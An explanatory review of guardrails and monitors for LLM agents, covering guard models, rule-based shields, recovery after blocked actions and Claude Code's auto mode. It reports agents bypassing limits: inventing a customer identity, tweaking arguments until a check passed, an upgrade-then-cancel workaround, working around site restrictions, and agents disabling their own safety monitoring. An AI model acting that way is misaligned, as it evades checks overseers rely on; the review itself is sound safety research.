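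The ProbGuard paper also reports tests on driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. The longest warning reached 38.66 seconds at a threshold of 0.7, but the false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. A monitor that also raises alarms on most or all safe drives can give early warnings without predicting violations well, so only the results at 0.3 are much evidence of prediction.

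ProbGuard includes a theorem that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability will probably be close to the true one. For the household tasks, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The researchers used 30 per task, so the theorem doesn't cover their results. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. The experiments also avoided the problem of reading messages, because about 200 lines of hand-written code turned the simulator's observations into facts.

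ReGuard, the guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, does start from text. It is a language model with one billion parameters that reads descriptions such as "The first obstacle is 26.06 m away", and it contains a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor estimates $Q(z,a)$, the smallest safety margin the run will reach if the agent takes action $a$ after the text history $z$ and the best possible recovery follows. The margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, and a negative margin is a failure. If $Q(z,a)$ is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy supplies a safe action.

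ReGuard follows the logic of the classical construction, but it learns which actions are safe by trial and error in a simulator instead of searching backward from the violations. The simulator computes the true margin during training, but in operation the model receives only the text.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard chose every action and reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs. A version that received the exact state instead of text did so in 85.2 percent, so reading text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 39.5 percent and GPT-4o reached 31.7 percent.

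The monitor was less reliable than the fallback policy. It approved nearly all the actions after which ReGuard could keep the car safe, but it would also have let through 44 percent of the actions after which ReGuard couldn't. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

ReGuard was also tested on a shopping website, where it had to get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. With one cart that started at $469.89, an ordinary small model removed cheap items too early and ended up at $118.98, while ReGuard planned ahead and reached $40.94. Over eight carts, which are too few to rank these systems, ReGuard and GPT-4o without training each succeeded seven times, and the smaller models succeeded four or five times.

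In a third test, the shielded action was a message. A simulated driver made the decisions, and ReGuard gave the driver advice when it predicted danger. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent with a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice. ReGuard received the steering direction from the simulator, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver rather than how well it could assess the situation.

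The main obstacle for a help desk is the simulator, which must reliably report whether each run ended in harm. An airline could simulate customers with a language model, as the help-desk benchmark does, but the guardrail would learn from customers who write like that model. Pandya and colleagues also train each guardrail for one fixed safety rule, so changing the rulebook would require retraining.

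### Choosing the rule and judging the run

A company with many policies needs a guard model that can find the right one. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to do this. The model reads the record of a run and short descriptions of about 30 policies, selects up to five to read in full, and labels the run safe or unsafe. During training, the researchers shuffled the policies and added decoys so that the model couldn't learn to choose by position. By the end of training, its selections included the right policy about 98 percent of the time.

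The evaluation covered RePolicy and 19 other systems on 7,369 recorded runs from six benchmarks, three of which date from 2026. Of these three, ATBench contains long runs in which harm emerges only after several plausible steps, HINTBench contains failures that occur without any attack, and AgentHazard contains harmful tasks split into steps that may each look legitimate. The score is F1 for unsafe runs. The "flag everything" column shows the F1 a system would get by calling every run unsafe, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe runs in each benchmark.

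| Benchmark | Unsafe runs (%) | Flag everything | RePolicy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DynaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 50.0 | 66.7 | 99.4 | 95.5 | 89.4 |
| R-Judge | 56.5 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 75.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65.4 | 79.1 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
| ASSEBench | 54.6 | 70.6 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 69.7 |
| HINTBench | 82.2 | 90.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| AgentHazard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 |
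| Average | | 79.8 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 76.5 |

RePolicy has the best average F1, but a system that flagged every run would beat 16 of the 19 others, including DynaGuard, one of the systems compared with MENTOR. F1 doesn't count safe runs that are correctly allowed, so when most runs are unsafe, a system can score well while raising many false alarms. AgentHazard has no safe runs, so it can't measure false alarms.

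The results for individual benchmarks are more informative. On ATBench, where half the runs are safe, RePolicy's score corresponds to about six mistakes in 1,000 runs. On OpenAgentSafety, its score of 62.8 means that it missed at least 30 percent of the unsafe runs, and more than half if it raised no false alarms. The OpenAgentSafety runs come from agents that used real browsers, file systems and messaging platforms, while RePolicy was trained on runs generated by a language model. This difference may explain part of the gap, though an earlier version of RePolicy, trained on the same kind of data, scored 72.2 on OpenAgentSafety.

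RePolicy's task is also easier than a shield's, because it judges a complete record that includes the consequences, while a shield must decide before the action runs. Jiang and colleagues recommend against using RePolicy as the only safeguard where the stakes are high, and suggest combining it with access controls and human oversight.

### Inspecting the computer instead of the log

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show what they changed. A screenshot may show a command to change file permissions without showing which files it affected. In *SCOUT*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a verifier that examines the computer itself after an agent has used it.

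In SCOUT's first stage, a language model reads the task and the list of actions and writes down what could have gone wrong. It doesn't get the agent's reasoning, because the agent may be mistaken about what it did. The second stage investigates these concerns with tools that run commands, open files, operate the screen and retrieve earlier screenshots. In one case, SCOUT found that an agent had made hidden databases of credentials readable by every user of the computer. In another, SCOUT opened the mail program and found that an email was already being sent, although the user had only asked the agent to add recipients.

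On a benchmark of harm that arises from ordinary requests, SCOUT reached an F1 of 75.4 for unsafe runs. The best verifier that relied on screenshots alone scored 69.1. Tools alone made little difference, since three verifiers that had them but didn't first list the risks scored between 29.4 and 41.7. When a single prompt told SCOUT's model to both list the risks and investigate them, the score fell to 53.1, and the model used an average of 204 tokens to reason about the risks instead of 1,642. The comparison isn't exact, because each verifier with tools judged a fresh set of runs.

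The researchers then used SCOUT to make an agent safer. Whenever SCOUT flagged a run as unsafe, they reset the computer, told the agent what it had done wrong and let it try again. The share of runs that ended unsafely fell from 30.2 to 17.2 percent. But some actions, such as cancelling an airline ticket, can't be reset this way. In a preliminary test closer to a real shield, SCOUT checked each action before it ran and blocked those it flagged as unsafe, and 19.8 percent of runs ended unsafely. The small difference between the two methods is encouraging, since a shield can't inspect the effects of an action that hasn't happened yet.

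For the airline clause, it helps to let the shield look things up. A guard model that has only the statement "I never boarded" can only assess whether the claim is plausible, but one with access to the boarding records can check it. The model still has to identify the claim as one that needs checking, which SCOUT's first stage is meant to ensure.

### How often a block would be correct

The share of unsafe runs ranges from half to all across RePolicy's six benchmarks, and half of ShieldAgent's runs are unsafe. Unsafe actions should be much rarer in ordinary use, so a guard with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its blocks.

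As an illustration, take a guard model that catches 90 percent of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe ones, and suppose that 1 action in 100 is unsafe. The probability that a blocked action really is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 0.15$$

Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are unsafe. The guard model blocks 90 of these and 495 safe actions, so only about 15 percent of its blocks are correct. On a benchmark where half the actions are unsafe, about 95 percent of the same guard model's blocks would be correct.

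Whether 15 percent is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. If an employee reviews each one, the airline pays for about six and a half reviews for every hazard caught, which may be worthwhile for large refunds but not for seat changes. If the agent gives up instead, 5 percent of all legitimate actions fail.

A larger share of the guard model's blocks will be correct if it is more accurate or if it checks fewer safe actions. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate in this example would have to fall from 5 to about 0.9 percent. Suppose instead that only 1,000 of the 10,000 actions change a booking and that all 100 hazards are among them. If the guard model checks only those 1,000, it still catches 90 hazards but blocks just 45 safe actions, so two thirds of its blocks are correct. A simple program can select the actions to check, because the name of the tool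 shows whether a call changes anything.

### Where a guard model fits

The strongest argument for guard models is that they can respond to dangers nobody has written a rule for. In one of SCOUT's tests, an agent converted a receipt to a PDF by uploading it to an outside website, and SCOUT identified this as a privacy risk from the task and the actions alone. A symbolic shield would have needed a proposition for personal documents, another for outside services and a rule connecting them. Guard models can also evaluate the messages an agent sends, which most symbolic shields do not check.

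An operator who relies on a guard model gives up the guarantee that a shield can provide. The best available substitute is a measured error rate, but it applies only to inputs like those tested, and RePolicy's scores range from 62.8 to 99.4 depending on the benchmark. Models are also a poor choice for rules about the order of events, which they judged less accurately than a monitor working from imperfect labels. An attacker who controls some of the text may be able to mislead the guard model as well as the agent.

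The two kinds of shield can work together, provided that the guard model can only add blocks. If a call runs only when both shields allow it, the symbolic shield's guarantees still hold, however badly the guard model errs. The guard model's mistakes then cause only inconvenience, while its correct blocks prevent harms that the rules don't cover. If the guard model can also overrule the symbolic shield, for instance to help a customer blocked by an overly strict rule, a single misreading can allow the cancellation that the rule was meant to prevent.

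## Whether agents still finish their tasks when actions are blocked

When a shield blocks an action, the agent still has to find a permitted way to complete the customer's request or explain that there is none. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an airline task in which a rule-based gate refused an agent's call to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket. The correct solution was to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights.

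Agents often miss such fixes, and some repeat the blocked call while others give up. In the tests of *LEANGUARD*, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that was told only that its calls had not run made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. Anand and colleagues found that stalling was the most common failure of the shields they compared with MENTOR, which is why MENTOR suggests an allowed call. Even without a shield, obeying prohibitions is often the easier part of a task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, agents broke no prohibition in 91.2 percent of 2,640 trials, and most failures came from not doing required work.

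An agent can also reach the goal by another unsafe route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner or an upload tool that doesn't require a scan. He et al. recorded a similar detour at the airline help desk, where an unshielded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, although the benchmark gave the run full credit. Their own eligibility formula would also accept the workaround if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

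### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how blocking actions affects whole tasks. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, in three arrangements. In the baseline, the model called tools directly. In Triad, the same model also acted as a planner, which chose the next step, and as a verifier, which approved or rejected each proposed action. Triad-Safety added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions.

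When the verifier rejected a proposal, the agent received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway. (*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a safer design, which permanently blocks the call once the retries run out and alerts a human.) The experiment had 2,970 runs, three per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the safe success rate, which counts only completions with no violation.

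| Model | Arrangement | Airline, completed | Airline, safe | Retail, completed | Retail, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Baseline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad | 25.3 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad-Safety | 23.3 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Baseline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad | 26.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad-Safety | 25.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

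The safe success rate stayed below 5 percent in 11 of the 12 settings. The verifier barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, but setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, so the "tax" in the paper's title is mostly extra computation.

Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, yet there were almost no safe successes. They conclude that the verifiers detect violations well but that the agents can't find compliant alternatives. Another possible reason is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, and the most common violation was a search with invented details. The rule that let the last proposal through after three rejections explains very little, since only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that limit.

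Sah and colleagues also report low recovery rates, but their agents failed most tasks whether or not anything was blocked, and tool errors seem to have hurt them more than blocks did. They count a recovery when a run with at least one block or tool error still completes the task. The rates range from 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks down to near zero in retail, though the near-zero figure is based on three safety rejections. The 21 percent is close to the 23 percent completion rate for the same setup over all airline runs. Across all runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3 percent of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7 percent when the verifier rejected something, 13.1 percent after a tool error and 7.7 percent after both.

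### An invented customer

Retail agents must identify the customer before they change an order. In one baseline run, a customer wanted to update a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal information and asked for another way to verify. GPT-OSS-20B searched for a customer named John Doe with the postal code 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the tool accepted the made-up identity, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

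For a shield, this is a failure to ground the state in evidence. The proposition *authenticated* should mean that this customer has shown who they are. Under a rule that accepts any successful lookup, as AGENT-C's does, the agent can make it true by guessing. The missing requirement concerns where the details came from. For each lookup $l$, some earlier message $m$ from the customer must contain them:

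$$\forall l\; \exists m\colon\; m \prec l \;\wedge\; \text{details}(l) \subseteq \text{text}(m)$$

Sah and colleagues proposed such checks, which they call strict grounding gates, but did not test them. For an email address or a postal code, the check is a text search that needs no language model. It would stop an agent from inventing a customer, but it would not stop a customer from typing someone else's email address.

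*LEANGUARD* applies a similar idea to consent. A confirmation works only once, and only for the exact action and arguments the customer saw. In the experiments, however, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a confirmation it shouldn't have.

In another of Sah and colleagues' examples, the state correctly came from the booking record rather than the customer's claim. A customer demanded a refund, claiming to have booked ten hours earlier. The agent tried to grant it, but the verifier rejected the step because the record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The agent then refused the refund, continued to rely on the record when the customer insisted, and transferred the customer to a human.

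The paper presents this run, by GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety, as a safe success, but its results list none for that combination on airline tasks. Either the run came from outside the main experiment or the audit counted it as unsafe. The paper also gives 93.7 percent both as the share of all retail runs with an invented identifier and as the share of unsafe successes with one. Agents do invent identifiers, but exactly how often is uncertain.

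### Checking the whole plan first

SOTERIA (He et al.) is designed to prevent dead ends by planning before the agent acts. A language model writes the plan as a small program that calls tools and branches on their results. Procedures such as cancelling a booking come from a library of already verified sub-plans, so the model mostly combines existing pieces.

A conventional verification program then examines every path through the plan to check that each call meets the tool's requirements, the plan never gets stuck, and no path breaks a rule. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a booking, finds that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks for flown segments. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one.

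While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against rules that people have reviewed. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps. For example, if a booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch for newer bookings disappears. The agent may depart from the plan as long as the monitor allows the call. After the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows which other steps are available. In a conversation, the planner writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

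He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from Barres and colleagues' benchmark, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with no shield and with three other systems. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check rules at run time, and NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call. Each entry below is a percentage of tasks from a single run.

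| Tasks | Model | No shield, completed | No shield, safe | Best baseline, safe | SOTERIA, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
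| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4 mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

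SOTERIA's conformance was 100 percent throughout, while no baseline exceeded 93 percent. Perfect conformance follows from the design, as it does with AGENT-C, so the gains in safe success are more informative. SOTERIA's safe success was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's.

On Toolathlon, Opus still completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without a shield. It completed eight of the 43 tasks with SOTERIA, all safely, and 13 without a shield, five of them safely. Planning also made conversations more expensive, raising the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and its cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

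### What the plan contributes

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed safely.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or plan | 48 / 34 | 52 / 28 |
| Unverified plan | 54 / 44 | 58 / 32 |
| Verified plan | 56 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 54 / 50 | 62 / 38 |
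| The same, with the monitor | 60 / 60 | 62 / 62 |

The monitor produced the largest rise in safe success with Gemini and matched the unverified plan's gain with GPT-5.4 mini. Adding it didn't reduce the number of completed tasks with either model. Verification alone had little effect, but sub-plans made plans easier to verify. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans passed verification, against 38 of 60 without them.

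The table has no results for the monitor without a plan, so it can't show whether the agents needed the plan to recover from blocks. AgentSpec is the nearest substitute, because He and colleagues translated their own rules into its format. With AgentSpec, GPT-5.4 mini completed 60 percent of the airline tasks, the same share as with SOTERIA, and completed 50 percent safely. The researchers repeated this comparison five times, with SOTERIA limited to three planning attempts instead of eight. SOTERIA then averaged 50.8 percent safe success and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the plan may add little for this model. The gap was much wider for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 70 against 26 percent, but that comparison was run only once.

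The largest gain was for Opus in retail, mostly because the plan overcame its hesitation to act, rather than helping it recover from blocks. Without a shield, Opus made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred 23 customers to a human instead. In one task, it made 11 calls to find the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. With the plan, it always made the expected change.

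That hesitation may also be specific to this experiment. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4 percent of the same 114 retail tasks without a shield. The low reasoning effort that He and colleagues set for their models may account for some of the difference. If so, part of SOTERIA's gain restores performance the agent would have had under other settings.

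### Blocking without a plan

Palumbo and colleagues' own shield, FORGE, is a rule-based monitor that explains its blocks but doesn't supply a verified plan. They tested it with three frontier models and four attempts per task. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. In the airline cases where FORGE blocked something, success was 31.1 percentage points higher than without it. Strong agents can evidently cope with blocks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

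Retail probably left less room for improvement. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 policy checks built into the retail tools, whereas the airline tools leave it to the agent to check eligibility.

A higher score doesn't always mean that agents complete more requests, because in 24 of the 50 airline tasks the right outcome is a refusal. In those tasks, a block can turn a failure into a success without the agent having to recover. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, therefore report them separately from the 26 tasks that require a permitted change. They compared ToolGuard, which runs fixed code that can't see the conversation, with PolicyGuard, a guard model that reads the conversation and names the missing step.

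With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard raised the share of refusal tasks solved in all four attempts from 96 to 100 percent, but it reduced the number of permitted changes completed in all four attempts from 13 to 5 of 26. PolicyGuard also reached 100 percent on the refusal tasks, and it raised the number of permitted changes completed from 13 to 15.

ToolGuard also seems to have made Sonnet act less safely. In the tasks with permitted changes, ToolGuard raised the share of executed changes made without a required lookup from 14.7 to 35.5 percent, while PolicyGuard reduced it to 4.2 percent. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents altered the arguments until ToolGuard's check passed. The comparison can't isolate the value of guidance because the guards also differ in what they block. ToolGuard stopped 78.5 percent of Sonnet's attempted changes, while PolicyGuard stopped 37.1 percent.

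*LEANGUARD* better isolates the effect of the message, since it applies the same rules with and without an explanation. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, completed 72.7 percent of tasks without a shield. They completed 68.9 percent when blocks came with no explanation and 70.9 percent when blocks came with the broken rule and a hint. This difference could be due to chance. With the explanation, the share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. Both of these shares understate agents' ability to recover, because some blocked actions had no permissible version.

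A program can sometimes correct a blocked action itself. *LEANGUARD* replayed 252 actions that had been blocked because of wrong arguments, and a search program found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received them, so the effect of the corrections on task success is unknown.

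Guidance matters more when the procedure is long. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), Kang, Yu and Hwang convert each rulebook into a workflow graph, and a second model tracks the agent's progress through it. After each customer message, this model works out the next required step and passes it to the agent. The table gives Pass^4 for GPT-5.4 on 40 telecom-support tasks, where the agent must diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and confirm the repair.

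| Help for the agent | Pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0 |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5 |
| The graph in its own instructions | 32.5 |
| A second model with the written policy | 35.0 |
| A second model with the graph | 67.5 |

The large gain came when a separate model tracked the agent's position in the procedure. Neither the procedure nor a guide was enough without this tracking. This is the clearest evidence that guidance itself can help agents finish their tasks, but PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee that unauthorized changes are blocked. It stops only the first one after each customer message, so an agent that repeats the call gets through.

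### What explains the difference

Sah and colleagues' safe success rates can't be compared directly with those He and colleagues report for SOTERIA, because the two studies count different violations. Sah and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the agent invents a customer. As printed, SOTERIA's retail formulas require only that some identity lookup came before the change, not that the customer supplied the details or that the lookup succeeded. Its other rules check that order and reservation numbers came from earlier lookups, but none checks that the customer's identity came from the customer. Nobody has shown that SOTERIA's agents avoided inventing customers, the most common violation in Sah and colleagues' study, and if they did, its rules about the origin of data can't explain why.

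Hand-checked rules explain SOTERIA's perfect conformance better than its task success. AgentSpec used a translation of the same rules, but in retail all four models had lower safe success with it than with no shield, by margins ranging from slight to marked.

Whether an agent still finishes its task after a block probably depends a good deal on how capable it is. Sah and colleagues' models completed fewer than 30 percent of tasks even when nothing was blocked, and an agent that can't do a task won't recover from a block during it. Model size is a poor guide to this ability, though. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests, a newer Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters completed 83.8 percent of tasks without a shield and 82.4 percent with a shield that explained its blocks.

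To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give weak and strong agents the same tasks and the same reviewed rules, then independently vary whether the agent gets a plan, whether the monitor is on, and what the agent is told after a block (a bare refusal, the reason or a permitted next step). An independent audit would check where each identifier came from and report permitted requests separately from those the agent should refuse.

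Such an experiment would also need far more tasks than most of these studies used. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50 percent, one run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 10 points, which is as large as SOTERIA's lead over AgentSpec with GPT-5.4 mini in the main airline results.

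## Reports from deployed agents and a systematic review of the studies

Benchmark designers decide in advance which actions are safe, so researchers can count a shield's mistakes. Deployed agents work on files and accounts that matter to their users, who never wrote down everything they want. Reports from deployment can therefore show how well a shield interprets real instructions, although most come from the companies that sell the agents. The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

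### A guard model in place of a human reviewer

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who see so many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, fixed rules let through calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and routine edits within the project. A guard model, rather than the user, judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

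The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Leaving out the outputs wouldn't work for an airline, since a guard model without the booking record would have only the customer's word on whether they had flown. In programming, the main question is often what the user has authorized, and the user's messages are the best evidence of that. Even so, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the guard model can't tell without the outputs whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

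Anthropic also tested the guard model with other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tools' outputs as well, it did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Each check has up to two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err toward blocking. The model then reasons at length only about calls that the filter flags. In the table, an "overeager" action goes beyond what the user authorized, for example when an agent told to "clean up old branches" also deletes the copies on a shared server.

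| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. The airline's rule about an explicit "yes" poses the same difficulty, because the customer must have agreed to the specific change. Anthropic tried rewording the guard model's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

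The 17 percent is a rough estimate, based on about nine of 52 actions, with a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval of about 8 to 30 percent. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4 percent may also be too low, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that the fixed rules let through.

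Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on harder cases, with very different results. Given 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about managing servers and software, auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions. Some of those actions never went to the guard model, so the figure measures the whole system rather than the model's judgment alone.

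### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

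The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. The test also used obvious dangers, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging consent.

People and the guard model often seem to miss the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed (about 5 percent), but 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15 percent). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 percent with auto mode alone to only 89.6 percent.

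Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve commands manually may do riskier work.

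At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one call in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 calls, all harmless, would still have a 10 percent chance of at least one block (assuming independent errors). Without knowing how long the sessions were and reviewing the blocks, we can't tell whether they prevented harm or were false alarms.

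### Giving the guard model facts from records

Before the change of default, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the guard model, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The main improvement was giving the guard model facts about the environment, such as whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The software can look these facts up, so the guard model no longer has to infer them from the conversation. This makes its inputs more like those of a symbolic shield, although a model still makes the decision.

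Auto mode also has "hard denies", which a user's consent can't override. One of them blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. With these rules, the guard model doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which is the judgment it makes worst, but some legitimate requests are refused.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, running each ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the guard model's effect, because attacks on Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Results for OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, better show what reviewing actions can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded when Codex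 had full access and 5.83 percent when its automatic review was on. OpenAI had released a newer version of the review by the time Anthropic published these results.

Companies also use other kinds of monitors internally. OpenAI built one for long-running agents. It reviews the whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a constraint, since a single action may look harmless. During evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Auto mode instead lets a blocked agent look for a safer route and calls in a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

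### Agents that treat a restriction as an obstacle

Letting an agent continue after a block works only if the agent looks for a permitted route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In other cases, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Removing a tool altogether is a crude shield, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading the state correctly.

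Such cases are a reason to write rules about effects rather than particular calls if the shield keeps the tools available, because a rule against one call still allows any other call with the same result. A rule such as "do not obtain data without permission" covers all of those calls, but then something has to recognize each new way of obtaining data, which often means interpreting text again.

OpenAI reported two incidents in October 2026 in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. This resembles auto mode's typical miss, in which the guard model treats an instruction as permission for an action the user never mentioned. If the agent and its guard model both interpret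 instructions this way, the guard model will fail in the same cases as the agent.

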